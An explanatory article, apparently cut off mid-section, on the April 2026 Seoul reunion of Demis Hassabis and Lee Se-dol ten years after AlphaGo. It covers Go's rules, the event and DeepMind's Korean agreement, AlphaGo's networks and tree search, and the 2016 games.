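# Demis Hassabis and Lee Se-dol in Seoul, ten years after AlphaGo

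## Who are Demis Hassabis and Lee Se-dol, and what is Go?

On 29 April 2026, Demis Hassabis and Lee Se-dol appeared together in Seoul. Hassabis is the British scientist who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Lee is the South Korean champion who lost to it in 2016. They met at Google for Korea 2026, the annual event of Google's Korean arm, held this year at the Westin Josun hotel to mark ten years since the match. Hassabis predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would bring a new "renaissance" in science, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, he had written of a "new golden age of scientific discovery" in his essay *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Lee spoke of AI as a collaborative partner but warned that people could lose the initiative in their own thinking,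 Son (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind says AGI frontier will open a new renaissance*.

### The game

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the pieces are small round stones placed on the 361 points where the lines cross. One player has black stones and the other white. Black starts, the players take turns placing one stone at a time, and a stone never moves once placed. The aim is to finish with more of the board than the opponent.

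Stones leave the board only when captured. A lone stone away from the edge has four neighbouring points, not counting diagonals, and is captured if the opponent occupies all four. A stone on the edge has only three such points, and one in a corner has two. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines are captured together, when the opponent fills every empty point next to the group. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Another rule stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same stone endlessly.

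Most of the score comes from territory, the empty points a player has surrounded, and captures matter less than beginners expect. Territory is easiest to enclose in the corners, where the edges of the board form two of the sides. Enclosing nine points takes six stones in a corner, nine along a side and twelve in the middle. Players therefore open in the corners, usually on the third or fourth line from the edge, because a stone nearer the edge gains too little and one farther out holds nothing securely. (AlphaGo's most famous play, Move 37 in the second game of 2016, was on the fifth line.) When neither player sees anything left to gain, both pass and they count the score. White gets a few extra points for having moved second, seven and a half in the 2016 match. Professionals often skip the counting because a player who is clearly behind resigns, as happened in all five games between Lee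 and AlphaGo.

Players measure their strength in ranks. Learners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu. The amateur dan grades come next, from 1 up to 7, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. Lee is a 9-dan professional, the highest rank. In an uneven match, the weaker player can take Black and place a handicap of two or more stones on the board before White's first move. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for roughly one rank. Handicap stones can therefore measure the gap in strength between any two players, including a person and a machine. In December 2019, Lee took two handicap stones in games against HanDol, a Korean program.

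The rules of Go fit on a page, but they allow an enormous number of positions. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Only about 1.2% of these are legal, because the rest include groups of stones with no empty point beside them, which the rules require to be removed. The Dutch computer scientist John Tromp and his colleagues calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.1 × 10^170, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (2016). By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a machine that had checked a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

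The number of possible positions does not by itself explain why computers took so long to master Go. Chess also has far too many positions to list. Tromp said in Vice's *After 2500 years a Chinese gaming mystery is solved* that nobody will ever know the exact number, and that he hoped to place it between 10^44 and 10^45. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It looked a number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions using a formula that its builders had largely worked out by hand.

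Both steps are harder in Go. The first four moves of a chess game, two by each side, can be played in 197,281 ways, compared with about 16.7 billion for the first four moves in Go. Scoring a position is harder still. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by adding up the values of the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and the worth of each depends on the other stones, sometimes even those on the far side of the board. Strong players judge this partly by feel, which nobody had managed to write down as a formula.

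### Go in South Korea

Go, which Koreans call baduk, reached the Korean peninsula by the fifth century. The International Go Federation estimated in 2016 that more than 46 million people worldwide knew how to play and over 20 million played, most of them in East Asia.

In South Korea, Go is also a profession, organized much like a sport. The Korea Baduk Association admits new professionals through a qualifying test, and children who hope to pass it may leave home early. Lee Ha-jin, a former professional, moved into her teacher's house in Seoul at nine and took only a few days off from study each year. Big companies such as Samsung, LG and the oil refiner GS Caltex lend their names to tournaments, as does the national broadcaster, KBS. Lee Se-dol won the country's team league in 2010, captaining a team named for the sea salt of his home county. The Korea Baduk Association put his career prize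 money at 9.8 billion won, about $8.4 million at the exchange rate in HanCinema's *Go Champion Lee Se-dol Loses 2:1 Against Korean AI*.

Go has enough prestige for a board to serve as a diplomatic gift. Two days before the reunion, Hassabis met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, and gave him a board that Hassabis and Lee Se-dol had signed, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus* (2026).

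### Lee Se-dol up to 2016

Lee grew up on Bigeumdo, an island off the south-west coast, and turned professional in July 1995, at the age of 12. Only four South Koreans had done so younger. In 2002, while still a 3-dan, he won the Fujitsu Cup, an international title, which suggests that rank tracked strength only loosely. In March 2003 he beat Lee Chang-ho, then the top-rated player in the world, to win the LG Cup. A second Fujitsu Cup in July made him a 9-dan, the top rank. He had risen from 3-dan in little more than three months.

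By early 2016 Lee Se-dol had won 18 international titles, second only to Lee Chang-ho's 21. CNN (2019) also gave 18 when Lee Se-dol retired, along with 32 domestic titles. Some sources, including Lee Yoon-seo's *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (2026), give 14 "major" international titles, probably leaving out his four wins in the Asian TV Cup, a fast-play event.

Lee Se-dol was known as much for his style of play as for how often he won. A New York Times interview, reprinted as The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), describes him as revered for his intuitive and creative style. The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* contrasts his bold moves, which could overturn a game, with the steady precision that earned Lee Chang-ho the nickname "Stone Buddha".

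Lee's game against Hong Chang-sik in April 2003 is an example. It was decided by a ladder, a pattern in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture them at every step. Beginners learn to check first where the chase will end. If it runs into a stone of the fleeing side, the ladder is broken, so the fleeing stones escape and the chaser is left with a long trail of weak stones. Lee, playing Black, played out a broken ladder on purpose. He used the chase to capture a large white group in the lower right, which revived dead black stones there, and Hong resigned.

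Go has several international titles and no single champion, so many accounts, including Hassabis's essay, are imprecise in calling Lee the world champion of 2016. Lee was also past his best years by then. He won 74 of his 88 games in 2010 but 53 of 80 in 2015, and Ke Jie, a Chinese teenager, ranked above him. Lee was still one of the strongest players alive. In *8 years later* (2024), a short memoir for Google's blog, he recalled that he had thought the invitation was for a casual experiment and had expected an easy victory.

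### Hassabis up to 2016

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, came to AI through games. The Francis Crick Institute's *Crick lecture Demis Hassabis* records that he took up chess at four, after watching his father play his uncle, and reached master standard at 13. Chess winnings paid for his first computer. His first AI program, written on a Commodore Amiga, played the board game reversi. Cambridge asked him to wait a year because he was so young, and he spent the time at the games studio Bullfrog. There, at 17, he helped design *Theme Park*, an amusement park simulation that sold several million copies.

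After earning a degree in computer science, Hassabis founded his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. He wanted its first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, to simulate an entire fictional country. The released version was much smaller, and reviewers were lukewarm. Elixir closed in 2005, and he went to University College London for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

There he and his colleagues showed that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, also have trouble imagining themselves in new situations. The journal *Science* listed the research among the top ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a biography from LCFI, a research centre at Cambridge. Hassabis concluded that remembering and imagining both involve building a scene in the mind, and he later proposed a "simulation engine" that people use to plan. A Go program that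 looks ahead does something loosely similar, but AlphaGo's search method came from earlier work on computer Go and drew little on the study of amnesia.

In 2010 Hassabis founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher at the university, and Mustafa Suleyman, whom he knew through family. From the start, they planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else", a promise Hassabis repeated in Seoul. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

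DeepMind's early work combined two techniques that recur throughout the story of AlphaGo. One is the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. To read a handwritten digit, for example, the network takes in an image, combines it with its numbers through many multiplications and additions, and outputs a guess. At first the guesses are worthless. The training procedure compares each guess with the right answer and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have brought the guess closer. After enough examples the network reads digits well, although no programmer has written a rule for what a seven looks like.

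Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program tries actions, and those that lead to a reward become more likely the next time. People have to supply only a way of keeping score, not the right answers, so the method suits games well. In December 2013 DeepMind announced a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games this way, with only the pixels on the screen as input, and it outplayed skilled people at some of them. Learning is harder when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. In Go the reward comes only at the end of the game, often after 200 moves or more, and the program has to work out which moves deserve the credit.

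DeepMind's larger goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis uses the term for AI with all human cognitive abilities. Others use a less demanding definition, such as AI that can do most paid work better than people, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines the term. Son noted that Google DeepMind gave no concrete definition at the Seoul event.

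### The match, and where the two men are now

Lee and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, Move 78. Hassabis says more than 200 million people watched.

Lee gave up professional play in 2019. He now teaches at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), in south-east Korea. English sources give his title variously as "special professor" (The Korea Times, 2026), "Distinguished Professor" (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, 2026) and "Adjunct Professor" (Hassabis's essay). He also designs board games and appears on television. In October 2026 KBS presented a five-part series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as washing windows on tall buildings.

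Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff about the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. When he met Lee in April, he was DeepMind's chief executive, as he had been in 2016.

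## What happened when they met again in Seoul in April 2026?

Google Korea organized the event where they met, supplied press photographs and presented products the same morning. Hassabis had spent the two previous days meeting the South Korean president, the science minister and the heads of the country's biggest business groups. This doesn't make what he or Lee said untrue, but Hassabis was describing the future of a technology his company sells, partly to people it hoped would buy it, and press reports mention nobody on stage whose job was to challenge him.

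### The programme

Google for Korea, the sixth event in an annual series, took place on the morning of Wednesday 29 April. Before it, Google DeepMind held a closed breakfast meeting, the "Leaders AI Roundtable", with 17 companies, including Hyundai Motor Group, the internet company Kakao and the retailer GS Retail, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub for Manufacturing* (2026).

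Son reported two guests' later accounts of the breakfast, which sounds more tentative than the speeches that followed. Kim Jong-yoon, chief executive of the company ScatterLab, had asked why AI models can solve very hard problems and still fail at simple ones, a pattern known as jagged intelligence. He was told that even the leading laboratories did not know exactly, and that a solution would take three or four fundamental innovations. Lee Se-young, who runs the AI company Wrtn, came away with the advice that models change every three months, so a company should build products in which it can swap one model for the next, and should not bet against the models getting better.

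At the main event, Yoon Koo, the head of Google Korea, called the 2016 match a historic milestone. He said South Korea was the fastest-growing market in the Asia-Pacific region for Gemini, Google's main AI model, and that 82% of users there defined AI as a partner for growth. The Asia Business Daily, which reported the 82% figure, did not name a survey behind it. Yoon also launched AI OLLIM, a brand for Google's AI courses in South Korea, aimed at young people, developers and start-ups.

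Two product presentations came after Hassabis and Lee spoke. Carolina Parada, a senior director of robotics at Google DeepMind, introduced Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an AI model for robots. She said that Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, now uses Gemini and can understand complex commands. Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics also plan to work together on Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. Boston Dynamics belongs to Hyundai, a South Korean company.

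Hyunjung Choi, a senior engineering director, then presented LearnLM, an education model that Google developed with teaching specialists. It is meant to help students find answers themselves instead of giving them the answers. This relates closely to the worry Lee voiced the same morning, though no report describes anyone on stage making the connection.

Google DeepMind also gave Lee a plaque of appreciation. Hassabis handed it over, and the two men posed with it for the photographers.

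### Who spoke with whom

Two days earlier, Asia Business Daily's *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea...Meets President Lee for AI Cooperation* had reported that Hassabis and Lee would hold a "special talk" titled "10 Years Since AlphaGo: The Vision of AI for Everyone". They would look back on the match and share behind-the-scenes stories.

It is not clear that the two men had that talk. A photo caption credited to Google Korea describes them as holding "a dialogue", but the accompanying article in The Asia Business Daily describes a conversation between Hassabis and the author Cho Seung-yeon, and gives Lee's remarks separately. The Korea Times reported that Hassabis talked about the match in answer to a question, but not who asked it. It did not quote Lee, though he appears in the picture.

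It seems most likely that Cho interviewed both men, in turn or side by side, and that Google's caption kept the wording of the announced programme. That would explain why the accounts differ. None of the news reports quotes either man answering the other, so Lee's warning should not be read as a reply to Hassabis's forecast. As far as the reports show, both men were guests looking back on the same match, and each made his own point.

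### What Hassabis said

The best record of Hassabis's words is the Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times, which appears to keep his spoken English. Other English versions seem to have been translated into Korean and back. The Asia Business Daily says it used AI translation for its English text, and Son's article contains an untranslated Korean verb.

The detour made his claim sound stronger. Yonhap quoted Hassabis as saying "I think we could maybe even like solve all diseases" within 10 to 20 years. In Son's version, this hedged hope became a flat prediction that AI "would conquer all diseases" over the same period. Yonhap's version is the better one for judging his forecast.

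His remarks about Seoul vary in the same way. Yonhap quotes him calling the city "the center of where it all started" and saying that the match "signaled the beginning" of the decade's advances. In The Asia Business Daily, he says the modern era of AI began in Seoul. Lee Sung Jun reported in *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul* that two days earlier Hassabis had made a stronger claim, telling the president that today's AI "was born in Seoul". A match can signal a beginning without causing it, and the stronger versions are also more flattering to a South Korean audience.

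Asked about the match, Hassabis called Move 37, AlphaGo's surprising play in the second game, the "most incredible moment" and said it showed that AI can be creative. He was more careful in his March essay, where he called the move a glimpse of what AI might do. He wrote that true invention would require an AI to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo had only found a new strategy within Go. The reports from Seoul do not include that qualification.

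Hassabis then turned from Move 37 to science. He said this kind of creativity could bring a new "renaissance" in which people flourish, and gave AlphaFold, his Nobel-winning work on proteins, as the first example. He also mentioned the environment and new sources of energy. He promised younger people something like "superpowers", since they would use AI tools to start businesses and make products. He added that even the leading laboratories do not yet fully understand what their models can do.

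Hassabis used the phrase "golden age" on two other occasions, and he seems to have meant slightly different things by it. Reports of his speech on 29 April do not include it. The March essay ends by saying that the breakthroughs since AlphaGo are leading towards AGI and a golden age. Shortly before that, Hassabis had argued that today's scientific models are too specialized for the largest breakthroughs, such as limitless clean energy or cures for diseases that nobody yet understands, and that those would need general systems. In the essay, then, much of the golden age still lies ahead and depends on AGI.

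When he met the president on 27 April, however, Hassabis said that humanity is already entering the golden age, according to Lee Sung Jun's paraphrase. The tense may be an accident of translation, but the two versions call for different evidence. Results that scientists have already obtained with AI can support or undermine the claim that a golden age has begun, but they are weaker evidence about a forecast that depends on systems nobody has built.

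The forecast about disease probably depends on AGI too. Hassabis told his hosts that he expected AGI within five years, and the 10 to 20 years he gave for curing disease would end between 2036 and 2046. On that timetable, general AI systems would have five to fifteen years to work on medicine. If AGI comes late, the date for curing disease will presumably be later too.

Some of this was prepared. At the signing ceremony on 27 April, Hassabis said that AI's effect would be ten times greater than the Industrial Revolution's and would unfold ten times faster, according to Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026). He repeated the comparison on stage two days later.

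### What Lee said

Lee called the match "an incredible stroke of luck" that became a turning point in his life, The Asia Business Daily reported. He said he had taken pride in playing creative Go, and that facing AlphaGo made him realize how limited his view had been. In Son's account, he also described the match as a precious memory and the start of an effort to redefine the meaning of his life.

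This is a generous way for a professional to talk about losing 4–1 to a machine, and it is also a claim about Go. Given Lee's reputation for creative play, his view of the game was unusually wide by human standards. But AlphaGo seems to have shown him that human players as a group, himself included, had been exploring only part of the game.

The warning is much less well documented. Among the English-language news reports of the day, only Son's includes it, paraphrasing Lee in one sentence as saying that AI should be a partner for collaboration and that humans could lose the initiative in their thinking. No direct quotation in Korean has been found either. Son's article also gets two dates wrong, placing the event on a Tuesday and the president's meeting on a Sunday, each a day early. These errors are no reason to doubt that Lee gave the warning, but they make the exact wording less reliable.

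"Initiative" could mean at least two things here. Lee may have meant that people who let AI think for them will get worse at thinking, or that they will keep their abilities but let AI decide which questions to ask and which answers to consider. In Go, the player with the initiative makes moves that the opponent has to answer. That sense would fit the second meaning well, but it is unclear from the paraphrase whether Lee had it in mind.

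Lee spoke as someone who had worked with AI companies. He had written about the match for Google's blog in 2024, and Hassabis's March essay quotes him calling AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reported that on 9 March, ten years to the day after the first game, Lee demonstrated a Go model for the AI start-up Enhans at the Four Seasons, the hotel where he had played AlphaGo. The news reports do not mention whether Google paid him to appear in April.

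These ties make Lee's warmth about the match less surprising, and his idea of AI as a partner fit well with Yoon's 82%. But his warning had no obvious benefit for the host, which makes it more likely that he meant it. His sincerity doesn't show that he was right. He returned to the subject days later, on 6 May, when he and his old rival Lee Chang-ho discussed human judgment in front of more than 200 people at Lee Se-dol's university, according to UNIST's *Beyond the Answer*.

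### The game with Shin Jin-seo

Hassabis played a commemorative game of Go that day against Shin Jin-seo, not Lee. Shin is a South Korean 9-dan and was the world's top-ranked player. He was still ranked first in July, according to Edaily's *Ten Years of 'AlphaGo'* (2026).

Little about the game is on record. A photo caption in Financial News places it at the Westin Josun during "AlphaGo 10 Years: A Great Journey", which may have been a separate gathering or part of Google's programme. The caption gives no result or handicap. The Asia Business Daily preview had described only a brief match, as a way of looking at how Go has changed since AI arrived. Shin was a sensible choice for that because he was about to turn 16 when Lee played AlphaGo, and he reached the top of the game in the years when professionals were learning to study with programs.

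### The agreement with the science ministry

The match was Hassabis's only public engagement on his 2016 visit, Financial News noted. The anniversary was one of his appointments during three days of business in 2026.

On the afternoon of Monday 27 April, Hassabis met President Lee Jae Myung, who also questioned him about AGI, jobs and basic income. The president had received the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia the previous October, and his government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, behind or alongside the United States and China. Later on Monday, Hassabis and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, attended the signing of a memorandum of understanding. Such memoranda usually state the parties' intentions and are seldom binding. The Next Web reported that the signing took place at the Four Seasons, the hotel that hosted the 2016 match.

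The memorandum ties DeepMind to K-Moonshot, a programme that the science ministry had recently launched to make research far more productive and to work on large national problems. DeepMind's contribution is mainly access to its models and its experts. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) lists five systems:

- AlphaFold, which more than 85,000 researchers in South Korea already use.
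- AlphaGenome, which helps scientists work out how mutations in human DNA affect what genes do.
- AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that looks for better algorithms.
- AI co-scientist, a set of AI agents that help researchers think up hypotheses and check them. DeepMind also offered advice to the ministry's own AI Scientist Project on how to use it.
- WeatherNext, for forecasting extreme weather and making better use of renewable energy on the power grid.

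The first partners would be Seoul National University, the science and technology university KAIST, and three biology centres that the ministry supports. DeepMind also agreed to work with South Korea's AI Safety Institute on research and good practice.

Most of this is tentative. DeepMind's announcement uses a form of "explore" five times, covering collaborations with the universities, faster AlphaFold predictions, joint work on the co-scientist, weather projects and internships for Korean students. It gives no budget, staff numbers or dates for DeepMind's own commitments. Financial News made the plans sound firmer, describing DeepMind's researchers as "directly participating" in large national research projects.

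The most concrete promise is the AI Campus, where Korean researchers can work with Google's AI experts. DeepMind describes it as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices", although the name suggests a site with buildings.

The Next Web and Lee Sung Jun called the campus the first of its kind in the world, while The Asia Business Daily and Financial News called it the first outside the United Kingdom. They may differ only on whether DeepMind's London headquarters counts as a campus. DeepMind's announcement makes neither claim, so "first outside the United Kingdom" is the safer description.

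Accounts of the promise to send staff also differ. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, said Hassabis had "instantly accepted" a request for at least ten people, though the president's office had its own reasons to present the meeting as a success. The same reports say Hassabis agreed to "actively consider" sending researchers, a much weaker commitment, and DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention the subject.

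On Tuesday 28 April, Hassabis met the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG to discuss AI and robotics, according to Financial News' *Hassabis Meets Heads of Korea's Top Four Conglomerates* (2026). Each company has something Google can use. Samsung and SK Hynix, part of the SK group, make memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge quantities. Hyundai's robotics company, Boston Dynamics, had formalized a partnership with Google DeepMind in January to develop a new humanoid robot, according to DigitalToday (2026). LG makes consumer electronics. On Wednesday, Hassabis praised South Korea for its strength in everything "from chips to robotics", fields in which the companies he had just met work.

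### What has come of it since

The president's side said the campus would open in 2026. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that it has. This is weak evidence of a delay, because a facility inside an existing office could open without much publicity, and the year has a few weeks left. There is also no clear public sign of the ten researchers.

The National AI for Science Center, which was part of DeepMind's announcement, does appear to be running. It was due to open in May, and Park Se-jeong (2026) reported in *Ha Jung-woo attends 'Innovate Korea 2026'* that Ha, vice-chair of the president's AI strategy committee, went there on 17 November during a tour of Daejeon. But the centre is the South Korean government's investment, and DeepMind had said only that it looked forward to collaborating, so the centre's progress does not show that DeepMind has delivered anything.

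In July, Google held another event in Seoul, this time to win more South Korean companies as Gemini customers, according to Nam's *Google eyes expansion in Korean enterprise AI market* (2026).

Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind in August. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind reorganizes around its AI business* that Google moved core DeepMind researchers, including the team behind the Nobel-winning work, onto products such as Gemini and AI coding tools. Google also decided to merge DeepMind's non-technical support teams into the parent company, according to Park Jin-hyung (2026) in *Google absorbs parts of DeepMind into headquarters*. These changes don't cancel the agreement with South Korea, and Hassabis may still be well placed to defend it as Alphabet's chief scientist. But the partnership depends on scientists having time for other people's research, and DeepMind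 probably had fewer such scientists after August.

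## How did AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, and how did Lee win one game?

AlphaGo beat Lee because it judged Go positions well enough that it needed to search only a small share of the possible moves. One neural network picked out candidate moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search combined their outputs. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo answered his Move 78 badly and kept rating its position as good for several more moves.

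*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo's design six weeks before the match. Its figures are for the version that played in October 2015. DeepMind kept improving the program until March, so some details had probably changed by the time Lee played it.

### Learning from human games

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a program cannot check every line of play. AlphaGo saved work by ignoring most of the moves and by stopping partway through a line to estimate who was ahead.

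The policy network handled the choice of moves by giving every legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves human players had made in about 30 million positions. These came from 160,000 games on KGS, an internet Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on that server. Training took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors, chips that suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

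The most accurate version of the network correctly predicted the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen before, compared with the previous record of 44.4%. Small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger, but the most accurate networks were also slow, which left less time for looking ahead. AlphaGo therefore used a smaller network in matches, which was right about 55% of the time.

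Along with the positions of the stones, DeepMind gave AlphaGo facts about every point on the board, such as how many empty points a group there had next to it. These facts also included whether a ladder, the diagonal chase that Lee once turned to his advantage, would succeed there. Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaGo learned through general-purpose methods. This is mostly fair, but people programmed the ladder check by hand from their knowledge of Go.

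DeepMind also trained a much cruder move predictor. It was right only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. AlphaGo used it to play out whole games.

### Learning from self-play

Next, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random so that it would not just learn tricks that worked against its latest version. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. After each batch of 128 games, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This sometimes made good moves less likely because they came from a lost game, but such errors tend to average out over 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games.

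After a day of this on 50 graphics processors, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ran 100,000 simulated games before every move, while the network did not look ahead.

AlphaGo picked its candidate moves with the original network, which imitated people, because it played better that way than with the stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest the reason is that humans choose from a range of promising moves, whereas self-play trains a network to focus on the single best move. The probabilities that guided AlphaGo's search were therefore predictions of what a human would play, which matters for Move 37.

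### Judging who is ahead

The self-play network was more useful for training the value network, which takes in a position and estimates the result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

DeepMind first trained the network on every position from complete human games. Successive positions differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network memorized the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each. Its errors on training and new positions were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

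### The search

AlphaGo used these networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. The "tree" is the branching set of moves and replies that the program has examined so far. Before each move, AlphaGo repeated four steps as many times as it could:

1. Start from the current position and follow promising moves until the line reaches the edge of the tree.
2. If the search has come this way often enough (about 40 times in the published version), add the new position to the tree and run the policy network on it.
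3. Score the position at the end of the line in two ways and average them. One score comes from the value network. The other comes from playing the game to its end with the fast, crude predictor and recording who won.
4. Use the score to update the running average of every move along the line.

The two kinds of score made up for each other's weaknesses. When AlphaGo used both, it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

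Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* argued that AlphaGo contained no novel insight, only known techniques and superb engineering. That is about right for the individual parts, but the value network was a good evaluation function for Go, which many researchers had thought impossible to build.

Step 1 needs a rule for what counts as promising. In each position *s*, AlphaGo follows the move *a* for which this sum is largest:

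**Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))**

- **Q(s,a)** is the average score so far of the lines that went through move *a*, on the scale from −1 to +1.
- **P(s,a)** is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search.
- **N(s)** is the number of times the search has chosen a move in position *s*.
- **N(s,a)** is the number of those times on which it chose move *a*.
- **c** is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried. It was 5 in the published version.

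Q is higher for moves that have done well. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as likely and that the search has not tried much. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it and grows a little each time the search tries another move.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A position has three legal moves, and the search has visited it 10,000 times.

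| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7,999 | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.138 |
| B | 0.3999 | 2,001 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The search visits B next, even though A has the better average, because it has explored B less. It doesn't try C yet because C's bonus is only 5 × 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.05. That bonus grows with the number of visits to the position. If the averages for A and B stayed the same, the search would first try C after a little more than 50,000 visits.

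The search then depends heavily on one result. If C scores 0.3, its sum is far above the others and the search returns to it at once. If it scores −0.2, the search will not try it again until the position has had nearly 1.5 million visits. So AlphaGo examines unlikely moves late, and it can take much longer to return to a move that looks bad at first and turns out well only after a long sequence.

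More time helps mainly near the top of the search tree. A processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second, and the largest version of AlphaGo had more than a thousand processors, so it could probably visit the current position a million times. A position several moves later gets only a fraction of those visits, so AlphaGo may never try an unlikely move there.

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move its search has visited most, rather than the one with the highest average value, because an average from a few visits can be a fluke. It then retains the part of the search tree that is still relevant and keeps searching while the opponent thinks.

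### From Fan Hui to Lee

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played at a faster pace.

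Fan was a much weaker player than Lee, and experts found errors in AlphaGo's play against him. Lee's confidence before the match was therefore reasonable, but he could not see how much the program had improved in the five months since those games. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, showed a graph of its progress in a later talk. According to notes on the talk in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover, the version that Lee faced was three to four handicap stones stronger than the one that had beaten Fan. Gaps between versions of one program may not carry over exactly to games against people, but a difference of that size is enormous among professionals.

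### The five games

Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, and the winner's prize was $1 million. Hassabis (2016) set out these terms in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* before play began.

| Game | Date (March 2016) | Lee's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Black | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | White | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Black | AlphaGo | 176 |
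| 4 | 13 | White | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Black | AlphaGo | 280 |

In the first game Lee tried an odd early move, apparently to test the program, and then attacked. AlphaGo fought back. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock.

Lee played more safely in the second game. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan player commentating in Korean, thought Lee lost because of mistakes in overtime, but Lee said he had never felt ahead. Spectators also had trouble understanding AlphaGo's late moves, some of which seemed to give away points. The program maximizes its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it will give up points to make a narrow win more certain.

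Lee went back to his own style for the third game and attacked early. When that failed, he started a large ko fight, a struggle over a point that both sides could keep recapturing if the rules allowed it. Some players had suspected that AlphaGo handled such fights badly. AlphaGo won this fight and the match with more than eight minutes of its main time unused.

Lee won the fourth game. He said AlphaGo had more difficulty when it played Black and responded badly to unexpected moves, DW reported. He still asked to play Black in the fifth game, which gave AlphaGo White. Fan Hui explained in DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, his commentary on the games, that Lee had already won with White and considered a win with Black worth more.

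Lee came close to winning the fifth game. AlphaGo made what looked like a mistake around move 48, and Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan who provided the English commentary, found it hard to say who was ahead at any point. Lee resigned after 280 moves, the most of any game in the match. DeepMind gave the prize money to UNICEF and to organizations that support science education and Go.

### Move 37

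AlphaGo played Black in the second game. After 35 moves, it held the upper right corner and had stones along the bottom, while Lee had white groups in the lower right corner and higher up the right side. Lee played move 36 between those two groups, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed its next stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the side facing the centre.

Go players call this move a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory there and the attacker gets strength in the centre. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line. Using it against a stone on the fourth line gives the opponent an extra row of territory, and players were usually taught that strength in the centre was not worth that much.

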